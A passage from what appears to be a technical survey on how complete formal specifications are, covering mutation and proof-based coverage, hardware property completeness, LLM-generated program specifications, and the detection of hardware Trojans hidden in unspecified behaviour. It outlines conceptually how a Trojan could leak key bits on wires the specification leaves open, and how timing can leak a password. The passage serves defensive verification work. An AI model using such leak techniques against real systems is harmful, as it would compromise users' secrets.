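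Where a proof is too difficult, a tool can search for a second result by testing. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a tool that tries random results first and then small changes to the intended result. If the tool finds no second result, that is only evidence that none exists, and the evidence depends on the sample of results just as a mutation score depends on the sample of programs.

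### Complete property sets in hardware

Hardware engineers had asked much earlier whether their properties were complete. In 1999, Katz, Grumberg and Geist built the most permissive machine that a specification allows and compared it with the actual design. If the machine has behaviour that the design lacks, the specification fails to exclude that behaviour. Claessen's 2007 analysis, which needs no design, looks for moments when a list of properties leaves an output open, and lets engineers mark the cases they left open deliberately.

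Jörg Bormann's method divides a circuit's behaviour into operations, such as a read or a write, with one property for each. It then checks that the operations cover every situation, follow one another without gaps, and together determine the outputs. If these checks pass, any two circuits that satisfy all the properties produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

Completeness in this sense is demanding. "Every request is eventually granted" can never fix an output, because it doesn't specify when the grant comes. One complete version requires a grant at the moment after each request and at no other time:

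¬grant ∧ G(X grant ↔ req).

This specification accepts system C from the earlier vacuity example but rejects every other sensible way of scheduling grants. It is also nearly as detailed as the circuit itself. An engineer who writes both can carry the same misunderstanding into each.

In 2017, Ghassabani and colleagues proposed a measure based on what a proof uses. Their tool finds a minimal set of parts of the design that is enough to prove the properties, and counts those parts as covered. This takes less computation than mutation because it doesn't need a separate verification run for every mutant. Tomb and Joshi's coverage measure for Dafny is based on a similar idea.

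Proof-based coverage can differ from mutation coverage when a design contains duplicates. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two identical detectors reports a fire, and the property is that the alarm sounds whenever there is a fire. If one detector is altered, the other still works and the property still holds, so mutation coverage counts neither as covered. A minimal proof needs only one of them, and either will do, so proof-based coverage counts an arbitrary one as covered.

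### Limits of a complete specification

Many specifications leave results open for good reason. An analysis of the published properties for AMBA AHB, a standard for connecting the parts of a chip, found very low coverage and concluded that most of the open behaviour was meant to give hardware designers freedom. Lahiri objects to a uniqueness check on similar grounds, since [4,5] and [5,4] are both right answers to one of the common-elements tests. He adds that a yes-or-no check scores a nearly complete specification zero, the same as an empty one.

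Lahiri's own measure, the share of altered results that a specification rejects, avoids the second problem. It counts a result as rejected whenever verification fails, but verification could also fail because the verifier is too weak. *Spec-Harness* (2026) uses a similar score but counts a rejection only if the verifier proves that the postcondition excludes the result. However, it needs a fault model for results, and it uses at most five altered results per test.

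Also, a specification constrains only what it mentions. Suppose a procedure compares a password with the stored one and must return "true" exactly when they match. This specification fully determines the returned value, but if the procedure stops at the first wrong character, its running time reveals how many leading characters were right, and an attacker can guess the password one character at a time. Neither a determinism check on the returned value nor a mutation score computed from the same specification can detect this.

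Finally, a specification may completely describe the wrong function. "Return true exactly when the year is divisible by 4" allows only one answer for each year, so it passes the check, but it wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. Finding such an error requires separate evidence of what the task is. *VerusEval* compares each generated specification with a reference specification, looking for inputs and results that one accepts and the other rejects.

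Tests can serve the same purpose. In one of Lahiri's cases, the task was to remove every element that occurs more than once, but GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each. The tests' expected results exposed the misreading. But a conflict between a specification and a test doesn't show which is wrong. In another case, the specification for cubing a number was right, and the test was wrong because someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125.

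### Hidden functions in unspecified hardware

In hardware security, nobody assumes that the producer is honest. Companies buy parts of their chip designs from outside suppliers, and a supplier may add a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious function. According to *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness*, ordinary verification mainly covers intended uses and is unsuited to finding deliberately hidden functions.

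Earlier methods for detecting Trojans assumed that a Trojan violates the specification, but only under rare conditions that tests are unlikely to reach. *Detecting hardware Trojans in unspecified functionality using mutation testing* (Fern and Cheng, 2015) described a Trojan that leaks secrets while changing only behaviour that the specification leaves open. This doesn't violate the specification, so the Trojan doesn't need a rare trigger.

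Suppose a circuit has data wires and a signal called "valid". The specification requires correct data whenever "valid" is true and doesn't mention the wires at other times. A malicious designer can put bits of a secret key on the wires whenever "valid" is false. The circuit still satisfies every property in the specification and so counts as correct. The competent programmer hypothesis is therefore true of it, but doesn't protect against the leak.

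Fern and Cheng use mutation testing to find such places. In the example, a mutant that changes the data wires while "valid" is false survives every check. This mutant marks a place where a designer could hide something, although an engineer looking for ordinary bugs would dismiss it as harmless. There are usually many surviving mutants, so Fern and Cheng also rank them.

How to rank them depends on whether one trusts the designer. Ben-David and colleagues treat a change in a signal's value as a sign that the designer paid attention to it, and suggest that engineers concentrate on such signals. This is sensible for finding honest mistakes, but a malicious designer would prefer behaviour that nobody pays attention to.

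Completing the specification would close these gaps, but Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, consider this impossible for complex modern designs. In slides on the same work, Fern (2017) describes two steps, first identifying the unspecified behaviour and then guaranteeing that it contains no Trojan, without specifying what that behaviour should be.

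In the example, the second step could use the same kind of query as the determinism check. A solver would determine whether two copies of the circuit, given the same inputs but different keys, can ever differ on their data wires while "valid" is false. If they can't, the wires don't leak the key at those moments. The engineer doesn't have to decide what values the wires should carry then, but does have to list the secrets and the wires an attacker could observe.

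The hardest part is distinguishing dangerous unspecified behaviour from harmless unspecified behaviour. *Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots* combines the properties with simulation records to find unspecified behaviour, then applies existing Trojan-detection methods to it. In a queue that should return items in the order they arrived, this uncovered missing functionality, so these methods can also find unintentional omissions.
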